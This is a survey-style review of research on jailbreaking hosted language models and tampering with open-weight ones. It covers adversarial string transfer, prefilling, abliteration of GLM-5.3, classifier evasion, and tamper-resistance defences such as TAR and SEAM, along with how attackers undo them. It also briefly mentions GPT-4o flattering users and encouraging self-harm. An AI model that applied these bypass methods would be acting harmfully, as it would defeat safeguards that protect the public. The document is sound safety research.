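Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that adding repeated sampling to existing prompt-search attacks raised success rates by up to 37% and made the attacks up to 100 times as efficient. Many common ways of optimising a prompt had little effect on how harmful the answers were, so using part of the computation to sample more answers worked better.

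Someone who controls generation can also alter the token probabilities while the model writes. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack of this kind that needs no gradients. The paper estimates that the attack takes a single pass through the model, compared with about 1,000 forward and 100 backward passes to optimise a prompt.

### From open models to closed ones

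Gradient search is usually a roundabout way to get harmful answers from an open-weight model, since prefilling and ablation take less computation. Unlike those methods, it produces ordinary text that anyone can paste into a closed model's chat window. Zou and colleagues optimised strings on the open model Vicuna, and in some runs also on Guanaco, another open model, then tested them on closed models with 388 new requests.

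| Closed model, 2023 | Request alone | Best single string from Vicuna | At least one of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The last column includes the strings optimised on both Vicuna and Guanaco. Even in 2023, transfer ranged from frequent to almost absent. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers and so resembled them. Longer searches sometimes reduced transfer because they fitted the strings more closely to the open models.

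Meade and colleagues then repeated the search and tried the strings on 13 open models. The strings worked on some models but did not, on average, increase harmful answers from Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one version of Starling 7B, all of which had preference-based safety training. Strings found on either Llama 2 7B or Llama 2 13B did not work reliably on the other. The researchers reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They caution that OpenAI could have changed its models or added filters in the meantime, which is a problem for repeating any experiment on a closed model.

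Similarity between models explains part of this variation. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 ready-made jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. It counted two models as similar if their activations grouped the same harmless prompts together. For highly similar pairs, how well a prompt worked on one model always predicted well whether it would work on the other. Training one model on another's answers to harmless requests made the two more similar and improved transfer, which fits the suggestion about Vicuna and ChatGPT. However, all the models in this experiment were open.

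Similarity between models may not predict how well attacks transfer across model families. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity with the transfer of GCG strings among 13 open models. Within a family, the two rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). Between families the correlation was −0.34, so models that were more similar by this measure tended to show slightly less transfer. An attacker who searches on one developer's open model and targets another developer's closed model therefore can't rely on similarity to predict whether the attack will transfer.

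GCG strings now seem to transfer poorly to closed models. *TAO-Attack* (2026), an improved version of GCG, reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a string found on Vicuna, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that GCG prompts found on Qwen3 8B succeeded on only 2.0% of requests to OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7% to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

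Other search methods on open models do better. With the reinforcement learning method proposed in that paper, prompts from the same Qwen model reached 64.0% on o4-mini and 71.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts optimised on Qwen2.5 14B succeeded in 17.5% of cases on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks can therefore still transfer to closed models, but their success depends heavily on the search method and the target.

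Being able to query the target can matter more than having another model's gradients. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) covers a related attack, in which instructions hidden in an email or document make an AI agent do something its user didn't ask for. Strings that GCG found on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. When one copy of GPT-5 wrote the hidden instructions and revised them based on the targeted copy's responses, the attack succeeded about 5% of the time. The same approach did better than GCG even on Qwen3 4B, where gradients were available, with a success rate of 45.2% compared with 24.1% for GCG. The researchers attribute this to GCG's instability when computation is limited.

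Wertheizer and colleagues also developed a defence against transfer. They trained five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so that their activations for harmful requests no longer resembled those of another model. GCG strings found on other models then succeeded at most 1.1% of the time, and for Mistral 7B the rate fell from 36% to 1.1%. This could protect a company that hosts an adapted open model and keeps the new weights private. Embedding attacks with full access to the weights still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the protected 14-billion-parameter models.

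## How holding the weights differs from jailbreaking a hosted model

Someone who jailbreaks a hosted model has to get every harmful request past the model's training and any filters the company has added, and the company can monitor the attempts. With the weights, an attacker avoids the filters and monitoring and only has to defeat the training once.

An invented example gives a sense of the difference. Suppose a certain kind of prompt gets a hosted model to answer a harmful request 30% of the time, and an independent filter misses 10% of the harmful answers. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

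0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

or about one in 33. Out of 100 attempts, the model refuses 70, the filter blocks 27 and 3 succeed. The company can log all 97 failures. If it suspends an account after five blocked answers, the attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful answer first is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A project that needs 20 harmful answers would take about 667 attempts and 36 accounts.

Now suppose the attacker downloads an open-weight model and edits it so that it refuses only 5% of harmful requests. Getting the same 20 answers then takes about 21 attempts. The filter and the log are gone, and the edit applies to every later request.

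The first calculation assumes that the model and the filter fail independently and that each attempt's chance of success is unaffected by earlier attempts. Real attackers look for a prompt that defeats both, and they reuse it once they find it. The company's protection then depends on how soon it notices and fixes the problem.

| | Jailbreaking a hosted model | Holding the weights |
|---|---|---|
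| What the attacker controls | The prompt, and any settings the company offers | The prompt, the start of the answer, the activations, the weights and all surrounding software |
| Who can observe | The company, on every attempt | Nobody, if the attacker owns the hardware |
| How long a success lasts | Until the company fixes the weakness or closes the account | As long as anyone keeps the edited file |
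| What the developer can do afterwards | Patch or withdraw the model for everyone | Change later versions only |
| What it costs | The search for a working prompt, then repeated attempts | One edit, or a download of someone else's, then the hardware to run the model |
| How much ability is lost | Almost none to most of it, depending on the jailbreak | Usually little, but the best open models trail the best closed ones |

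### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

In September 2026 Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which directly compared the two situations. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, and a larger version of the GLM-5.3-Flash model that Shi and colleagues edited. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models.

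*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post by an advocate of running models locally, reports that the researchers tried each of three methods 50 times in a simulated world.

| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Same method on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that it is taking part in a security exercise | 64% | Tried, and Claude refused |
| Prefilling the start of the model's reasoning | 92% | Not possible, because the API doesn't allow it |
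| Abliteration | 100% | Not possible without the weights |

Only the cover story row compares both developers' models under the same conditions. The other two rows show what Anthropic withholds from its customers and don't show whether Claude's training is harder to defeat. It may not be much harder, since Claude Sonnet 4 readily continued the harmful answers that Zhang and colleagues had started for it. Even the cover story results don't isolate the effect of training, because the Claude models had their safeguards in place. The 64% figure comes from 50 attempts, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way.

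The weight edit took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400. According to Vonk, the edited model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see open weights as dangerous. Vonk notes that GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival and that the report ends with a request for governments to test the model's successors. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the cover-story comparison, which depends on Anthropic's choice of scenarios, and about Anthropic's statement that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". It matters less for the other two methods, because Struppek and colleagues' prefilling tests and Shi and colleagues' edit of GLM-5.3-Flash gave much the same results.

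The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also reached this general conclusion when it examined the previous version of the model in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards withstand prompts.

### Monitoring and patching

A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, look for misuse in their traffic and enforce its usage policy. Casper and colleagues point out that these measures all depend on the company controlling the API through which people use the model. The company can also act on patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one account asking for separate parts of an attack over several weeks.

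Anthropic describes such a system in detail in a post on the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, detect and block dangerous requests. They sort cybersecurity work into four categories, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as fixing a known bug. They also block a "safety margin" of requests near the boundary that are probably harmless. Anthropic can widen or narrow this margin without retraining the model, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which adds protection but also blocks more legitimate work.

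The company also invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks for Fable 5 and has drafted a scale for rating them, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating adds up four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. Anthropic may raise the rating if a fix would take a long time.

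The scale is for prompts, but it can also be applied to an edited open-weight model. A single edit works on nearly every kind of task. Once someone has published the edited model, anyone can find it and use it with little skill. No one can fix the copies already in circulation. The remaining criterion, the gain over existing tools, depends on how capable the model is.

Anthropic measures that gain against what is available at the time, and illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By this reasoning, each more capable open-weight model lowers the rating of jailbreaks that unlock similar abilities in a hosted model, because attackers have less need of the hosted model,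 even though it is no safer than before.

### Recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, and customers could not keep using the faulty one because it ran on OpenAI's servers.

Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model later that year. By the time they wrote, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI could stop distributing the file and ask Hugging Face to remove it, which would make the model harder to find. But it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. (OpenAI has not tried to recall gpt-oss. The comparison concerns what it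 could do if someone found a serious fault.)

The GPT-4o fault had nothing to do with jailbreaking, but it shows that recall also protects against problems nobody anticipated, including those that affect users who don't want to misuse the model. Recall can't undo the harm done before a company acts, and it works only if the company is willing to use it. The same control lets a company change a model, raise its price or discontinue it against its customers' wishes. Vonk gives this as a main reason for running models locally.

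The developer of an open-weight model can change every copy only before releasing it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, believed that no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

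The delay could provide only limited protection. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the safeguards that Z.ai said it had added: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems run on Z.ai's servers, so only the training went out with the weights, and Anthropic's researchers removed it.

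An edited model loses some of its value over time, even though nobody can recall it. Its abilities stay as they were at release, while software makers fix the flaws it can find and newer models surpass it.

### What an attempt costs

A failed attempt to jailbreak a hosted model costs the attacker very little money. The bigger drawbacks are the time spent searching for a prompt, the risk of losing the account, and the information that each failure gives the company. After each patch, the attacker has to start again.

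With open weights, an attacker pays most of the cost up front. If an attacker spends $4,400 on an edit and then makes 10,000 requests, the edit adds 44 cents to each. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need only about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200, which would lower the added cost to 12 cents per request. Most people don't need to pay even this, because others published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

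GLM-5.3 is harder to run than the small models used in most published research. Vonk notes that it needs data-centre hardware, so an attacker who has none must rent it. The cloud company then knows who is paying for the machines, even if it doesn't inspect what they compute. But the rent need not be high. In one of Anthropic's sessions, GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known flaw in Chrome into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices for its own hosted version, the run would have cost $20.40.

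### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can succeed and still leave the attacker with a poor answer. The prompt may bury the request in a long story or disguise it in a code, which the model has to work through while also answering the question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this loss in quality in *The Jailbreak Tax*.

It is hard to measure how much a jailbreak worsens a model's answers, because judging instructions for making a weapon takes an expert, and researchers seldom have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They did this to Llama 3.1 models with a system prompt or by fine-tuning. The system prompt alone made the 70-billion-parameter version refuse more than 99% of a set of school maths problems.

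For Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers relied on the model's existing refusals and reworded maths problems to be about things like bombs. To check that the rewording had not made the problems harder, they reworded them again to be about unicorns and other harmless, unusual subjects, and kept only the problems the model solved in that form.

They applied eight kinds of jailbreak and calculated the tax as

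tax = (A_base − A_jail) / A_base

where A_base is the accuracy of the unrestricted model and A_jail is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it no longer refuses. If the unrestricted model solves 90% of the problems and the jailbroken one solves 45% of those it attempts, the tax is 50%. Leaving refusals out of A_jail keeps the quality of the answers separate from the success rate.

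The loss of accuracy from jailbreaking varied widely, even between attacks with similar success rates. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an AI answering forbidden questions, caused almost no loss. Methods in which another language model keeps rewriting the request reduced accuracy much more, by up to 92% on maths. Because the best attacks left accuracy nearly intact, the refusal training can't have destroyed much ability.

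These results come from 2024 models, and stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Many of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking Anthropic's safeguards. The researchers used five multiple-choice tests of biology and general science, tried ten ways of phrasing each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the most capable of the five, lost 7.7% when it had the maximum time to reason.

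Much of the improvement came from deciphering requests. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request in a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Weaker models were accidentally protected because they couldn't answer a question they couldn't decipher, and this protection disappears as models improve.

The tax was higher for tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment where the model had to act as an agent, the tax averaged 40% across a selection of the jailbreaks for a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. If this pattern holds more widely, jailbreaks would interfere more with a long cyberattack than with a question about biology. The evidence for this is thin. It consists of five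 multiple-choice tests, whose limits Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, and one preliminary experiment.

Editing the weights adds nothing to the prompt, so the model has only the request itself to process. This is consistent with the small changes in general ability that Arditi et al. and Shi et al. measured. But tampering can also reduce general ability, as it did for the ablated gpt-oss-20b and for Qwen3 8B after careless fine-tuning.

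An attacker who chooses an open-weight model also gives up whatever advantage the best closed models have. For cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

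Estimates of GLM-5.3's cyber ability depend on how successes are counted. In Anthropic's tests, it built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected defenders. On the same benchmark, CAISI gave partial credit and took the best of three attempts per task, scoring GLM-5.3 at 61.1% and the best US model at 100%. It put the overall gap in cyber ability at about four months. Both organisations tested the US models with their safeguards off, so the figures compare what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

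A very good jailbreak of a hosted model may give an attacker a more capable model than editing an open-weight one would. Even after the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning did better than an unrestricted Sonnet 4.5 on all five of Zhu and colleagues' tests.

### Hosted models that attackers can still break

Skilled attackers can succeed against Claude where simple techniques fail. Zhu and colleagues also tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a request so that it gets past a company's classifiers. The attack needs no access to the weights or gradients. Against the three Claude models that had such classifiers, it evaded them on 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. The added text mostly affects the classifier, and the model can ignore it and answer as usual.

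The test used only 25 harmful requests, and it counted every exchange that the classifier let through, presumably including any in which the model refused. Even so, it undermines the independence assumed in the invented example. If an attacker finds text that raises the filter's miss rate from 10% to 95%, the success rate increases from 3% to 28.5%, and the filter no longer flags most of the successes. The company can still find them later in its records and retrain the classifier. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers who argue that a model is safe not count on jailbreaks to make its answers worse.

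Fine-tuning services fall between holding the weights and jailbreaking a hosted model. Several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite used these services, as Murphy and colleagues did for jailbreak-tuning. One successful fine-tuning run affects every later request, as a weight edit does, but the developer can still filter the altered model's answers or delete the copy. In the invented example, fine-tuning that made the model comply 95% of the time would raise the success rate to only 9.5% if the filter stayed in place.

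Some open-weight models refuse so few harmful requests that an attacker has little reason to tamper with them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyber exploits, and a cover story alone got GLM-5.3 to comply in most of Anthropic's trials. Making refusals harder to remove would achieve little for requests like these unless the developer first trained the model to refuse them.

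## Training safeguards to withstand modification

The developer of an open-weight model has to finish its safeguards before release, and an attacker can then study them and decide how long to train against them. Researchers have nevertheless tried to build safeguards that keep working after someone changes the weights, a property they call tamper resistance.

An attacker needs a model that will answer harmful requests and can still answer them well. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15 defences by which of these conditions each is mainly meant to prevent. Most, including TAR, are meant to stop fine-tuning from making the model harmful. Others, including SEAM, are meant to destroy the model's general ability when someone trains it on harmful data.

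### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They began with a version of Llama 3 8B that already had an ordinary safeguard, then repeated the following steps, 750 times in their main experiments:

1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps. Call the result attack(θ).
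2. Measure how well the attack worked, using a tamper-resistance loss L_TR that is low when the attacked copy is still safe.
3. Change the original weights θ in the direction that lowers this loss, so that the next simulated attack ends with a safer model.

The full objective also includes a term that preserves the model's usefulness:

minimise over θ: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

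E is the average over simulated attacks, and the two λ values set the relative weights of the terms. L_retain combines the model's prediction error on ordinary text with how far its residual stream has moved since this training began.

Computing the exact gradient for step 3 would require tracing how a change to θ affects all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computation. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore wrote the attacked weights as θ + Δ and treated Δ as fixed. This let them use the gradient at the attacked weights as the gradient for the original ones.

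The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An obvious option is to reward a high prediction error on hazardous text after the attack. When the researchers tried this, the model learned to have a very high error for the first few steps of an attack, after which the simulated attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by maximising the entropy of the attacked model's predictions:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

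Entropy is highest when every token in the vocabulary has the same probability, so a model with high entropy on hazardous text is close to guessing. With the entropy loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step. For refusals, the training used a DPO loss that favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

They then tested the finished model with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of which differed from those in training. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, the original Llama scored 70.5%. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with other safeguards averaged between 61% and 66%. But TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on other academic subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

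TAR did much less to protect refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model answered an average of 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's score for conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, designed SEAM around the relationship between two gradients. One, g_harmful, is the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers, and the other, g_benign, is the gradient of its error on ordinary ones. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful answers moves the weights by −η · g_harmful at each step. For a small step, the error on ordinary answers changes by approximately

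ΔL_benign ≈ −η (g_benign · g_harmful)

The attack makes the model slightly better at ordinary tasks if the two gradients point in similar directions, giving a positive dot product, and worse if they point in opposite directions, giving a negative one. For example, if a model had only two weights, with g_benign = (1, 2) and g_harmful = (−2, −1), the dot product would be −4. An attack step with η = 0.01 would then raise the error on ordinary answers by about 0.04, and hundreds of such steps could ruin the model.

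SEAM trains the model to have opposing gradients by minimising

L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_harmful, g_benign)

The cosine is −1 when the gradients are exactly opposed. L_unlearn raises the model's error on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps to reduce that error and does more damage to the model in the process. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It also keeps the model usable, since general performance fell close to random guessing without it.

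Minimising the cosine requires knowing how each gradient changes as the weights change. The full set of these second derivatives is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate the effect by shifting the weights slightly and computing the gradients again.

In tests on Llama 2 7B, SEAM had little effect on normal use. The average score on four general tests fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. The model stayed mostly safe under weak attacks. Under the strongest of the main attacks, its average general score dropped below 30%, which is near guessing on some of the tests. SEAM also protected against kinds of harm that were missing from its training data.

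An attacker might respond by following the sum g_harmful + g_benign, because the formula for ΔL_benign applies only to someone who follows g_harmful alone. If both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is c, following the sum changes each error by about −η(1 + c), so both errors fall unless the gradients are exactly opposed. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood an attack that also trained on ordinary tasks. They still list attacks designed to preserve ability for further research, and they had not tested SEAM on very large models.

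### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

TAR and SEAM draw on unlearning, which is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. Some unlearning methods, such as GradDiff and NPO, train the model to predict hazardous text badly. Others, such as RMU and RepNoise, push the model's activations for such text towards random noise. Developers judge success by whether the model can still answer questions on the subject.

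A model can fail a knowledge test after unlearning without having lost the knowledge. If unlearning disrupts a few steps between the stored information and the answer, the score drops to chance while most of the information remains in the weights. An attacker then only has to repair those steps, which takes much less training than teaching the subject from scratch.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the knowledge returns. They retrained protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on hazardous biology, again with multiple-choice questions where guessing scores about 25%. The table shows results for the second highest of five learning rates.

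| Method | Accuracy before retraining | Average steps of retraining | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 30 | 63.4% |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30 | 62.7% |
| NPO | 28.2% | 40 | 61.6% |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 63.8% |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 70 | 61.6% |

TAR took about twice as many steps to undo as RMU, but still only 66. At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model scored only 31% after 510 steps. A researcher who tested only that setting would have concluded that TAR worked.

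As in the earlier tests of unlearning, some of the recovered knowledge could have come from the retraining data. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, avoided this problem by retraining a TAR model on text its developers had chosen as safe for it to remember. That text should not have contained the hazardous knowledge, yet the model regained most of its lost accuracy on hazardous biology. A model protected with RepNoise also went back to answering many harmful requests after training on 100 harmless questions and answers. Qi and colleagues argue that if a model had really lost some information, training on data without that information could not restore it.

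Researchers got around one version of TAR without retraining the model. The model scored about 25% on hazardous biology in the standard test, which compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. When the researchers asked the same questions in a chat format and read the full answers, it scored above 45%. A later version no longer had this weakness, but it was too cautious about harmless biology questions.

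### Durability under other people's attacks

Qi and colleagues also repeated some of the original attacks on TAR, using its developers' code. The developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on hazardous biology to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds. For all three, the best run exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of the original Llama. Average results can understate the risk, because an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

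The TAR model produced extremely large gradients at the start of fine-tuning, which likely explains why some attacks failed. The resulting changes seem to have damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Attacks that began more gently avoided the damage and recovered most of the knowledge every time. So TAR may have protected the knowledge largely by making the first few steps of training unstable, which is a much weaker barrier than removing the knowledge.

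The presentation of TAR's results also made it look stronger than it was. Qi and colleagues examined an earlier version of the TAR paper, which claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and reported an average over 28 biology attacks. Twenty of those attacks used the same method on the same data with different settings. The average hid a result from the TAR paper's own tests, which had shown that fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter largely defeated TAR.

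Qi and colleagues suggest that developers limit their claims the way makers of safes do. One rating for burglar-resistant safes certifies only that an expert with a specified set of common tools can't open the safe within 15 minutes. A buyer can see from a claim like this what the safe has not been shown to resist, such as a longer attempt or a different tool.

Casper and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and reached a similar conclusion. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In tests by other researchers, the best tamper resistance that Casper and colleagues knew of lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and dozens of steps were enough to undo leading unlearning methods. Defences that lasted longer usually made the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

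Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences against an attacker who keeps fine-tuning. They applied each defence to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the defended models on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model became more harmful than it was at release. The average StrongREJECT score rose by 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished with scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

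Some defences held up better than others. VAA, which trains the model to stay safe when its weights shift slightly, kept harmfulness low throughout on Zephyr 7B. Some other models became harmful only when they also lost general ability, which may be enough to frustrate an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues classified TAR and SEAM but did not include them in these tests.

Some researchers trace the common weakness of these safeguards to how developers define the attacker. A defence may protect against weight changes up to a certain size, or against simulated attacks of a certain length. After release, nothing keeps the attacker within those limits. The developer could simulate longer attacks, but the attacker acts afterwards and can run a longer one still.

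*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a newer method that tries to widen the limits by using stronger simulated attacks during training. As attacks grew longer in the paper's own tests, PATCHER's advantage over other defences stayed about the same. However, ordinary instruction data seemed to interfere with its protection more than maths data did. Independent tests will matter more than these, given what happened to TAR's early results.

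### A limit on slowing the attacker down

If a safeguard can only delay an attacker, a developer might still hope to make the delay long enough to be impractical. Rosati and colleagues examined this possibility mathematically. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest possible loss after about

k = √(2Ld² / ε) − 1

steps, where d is the distance from the starting weights to the solution and L is the greatest curvature of the loss. High curvature slows training because the gradient changes quickly from one point to the next, so large steps overshoot. A neural network's loss is not a simple bowl, but curvature limits the speed of training there too.

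The formula gives a developer two quantities to increase, d and curvature. Raising d is difficult because a pretrained model's weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks. Rosati and colleagues also considered trapping the attacker in a region where every small change increases the loss, but such regions are rare in large networks and very hard to find. The remaining option is to increase curvature.

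A developer can raise the curvature without changing any of the model's answers. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input x by two weights, so that y = v · w · x, and have a loss of ½(y − t)², where t is the target. The curvature with respect to v is (w · x)². If the developer multiplies w by 100 and divides v by 100, y stays the same for every input, but this curvature becomes 10,000 times as large. By the formula above, a 10,000-fold increase in L means about 100 times as many steps.

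Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, is designed to slow training by altering a model's weight matrices. It greatly increases how much a few chosen matrices stretch certain directions and inserts extra layers that cancel the added stretching. Applying it to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds. It slowed training as intended when the person training the model did not try to get around it.

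An informed attacker can undo it, though. In the tiny model, they only have to divide w by 100 and multiply v by 100. Rosati and colleagues proved more generally that, for a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore the original speed while increasing the model's size only linearly. Simulating longer attacks or raising the curvature more cleverly won't overcome this limit. A defence would have to work in a way that isn't equivalent to slowing training.

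Such methods can still be useful despite the proof, because many people weaken refusals by accident when they customise a model on harmless data, and they have no reason to look for a way around the protection. But SpecDef slows all fine-tuning, so a developer who used it would also make the model harder to adapt for harmless purposes.

### Removing refusals without any training

TAR and SEAM assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues questioned this assumption in May 2026, because if a model already has harmful knowledge from pretraining, an attacker only has to stop it from refusing. They applied each defence to Llama 3.1 8B and then attacked it with directional ablation and with the short, general prefilled opening described earlier. The table shows the share of harmful requests from the BeaverTails benchmark that each model answered.

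| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Directional ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| With TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM made the model refuse more often before the attack but gave it little protection against ablation. SEAM trains the model so that moving its weights against g_harmful damages it. Ablation moves the weights in a direction derived from the model's activations, and SEAM's training doesn't make that movement especially damaging. Ablation reduced the SEAM model's accuracy on MMLU only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

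The way these success rates were counted favors the attack. Kuo and colleagues edited one layer at a time, at three strengths for each of the 32 layers, which gave 96 versions of the attack. They counted a request as answered if any version worked, while the unattacked model got one try. A real attacker could also try every version, but would have to look through many failures to find the successes.

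They therefore also measured smaller attacks. On the SEAM model, a single version chosen at random succeeded on only 4% of requests, but one chosen for its performance on other requests succeeded on 58%. A practical attacker therefore needs just one good edit. For TAR, a version chosen in the same way succeeded on 6%, barely above the 5% without an attack, so much of TAR's increase to 26% came from many attempts.

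TAR's apparent strength here depends on the model and on which judge scores the answers. On a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, ablation succeeded on 76% of requests despite TAR. When Kuo and colleagues used a different judge in a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, ablation succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests to the TAR model, compared with 99% for the ordinary model. The tables in their paper give conflicting results for TAR on two other benchmarks, so those results are inconclusive.

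The TAR model was also much less capable to begin with, scoring 47.4% on MMLU compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model. Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR resisted better because its activations separate harmful and harmless requests more clearly. Part of the difference could also arise because a damaged model gives worse answers, which a judge would be less likely to count as harmful.

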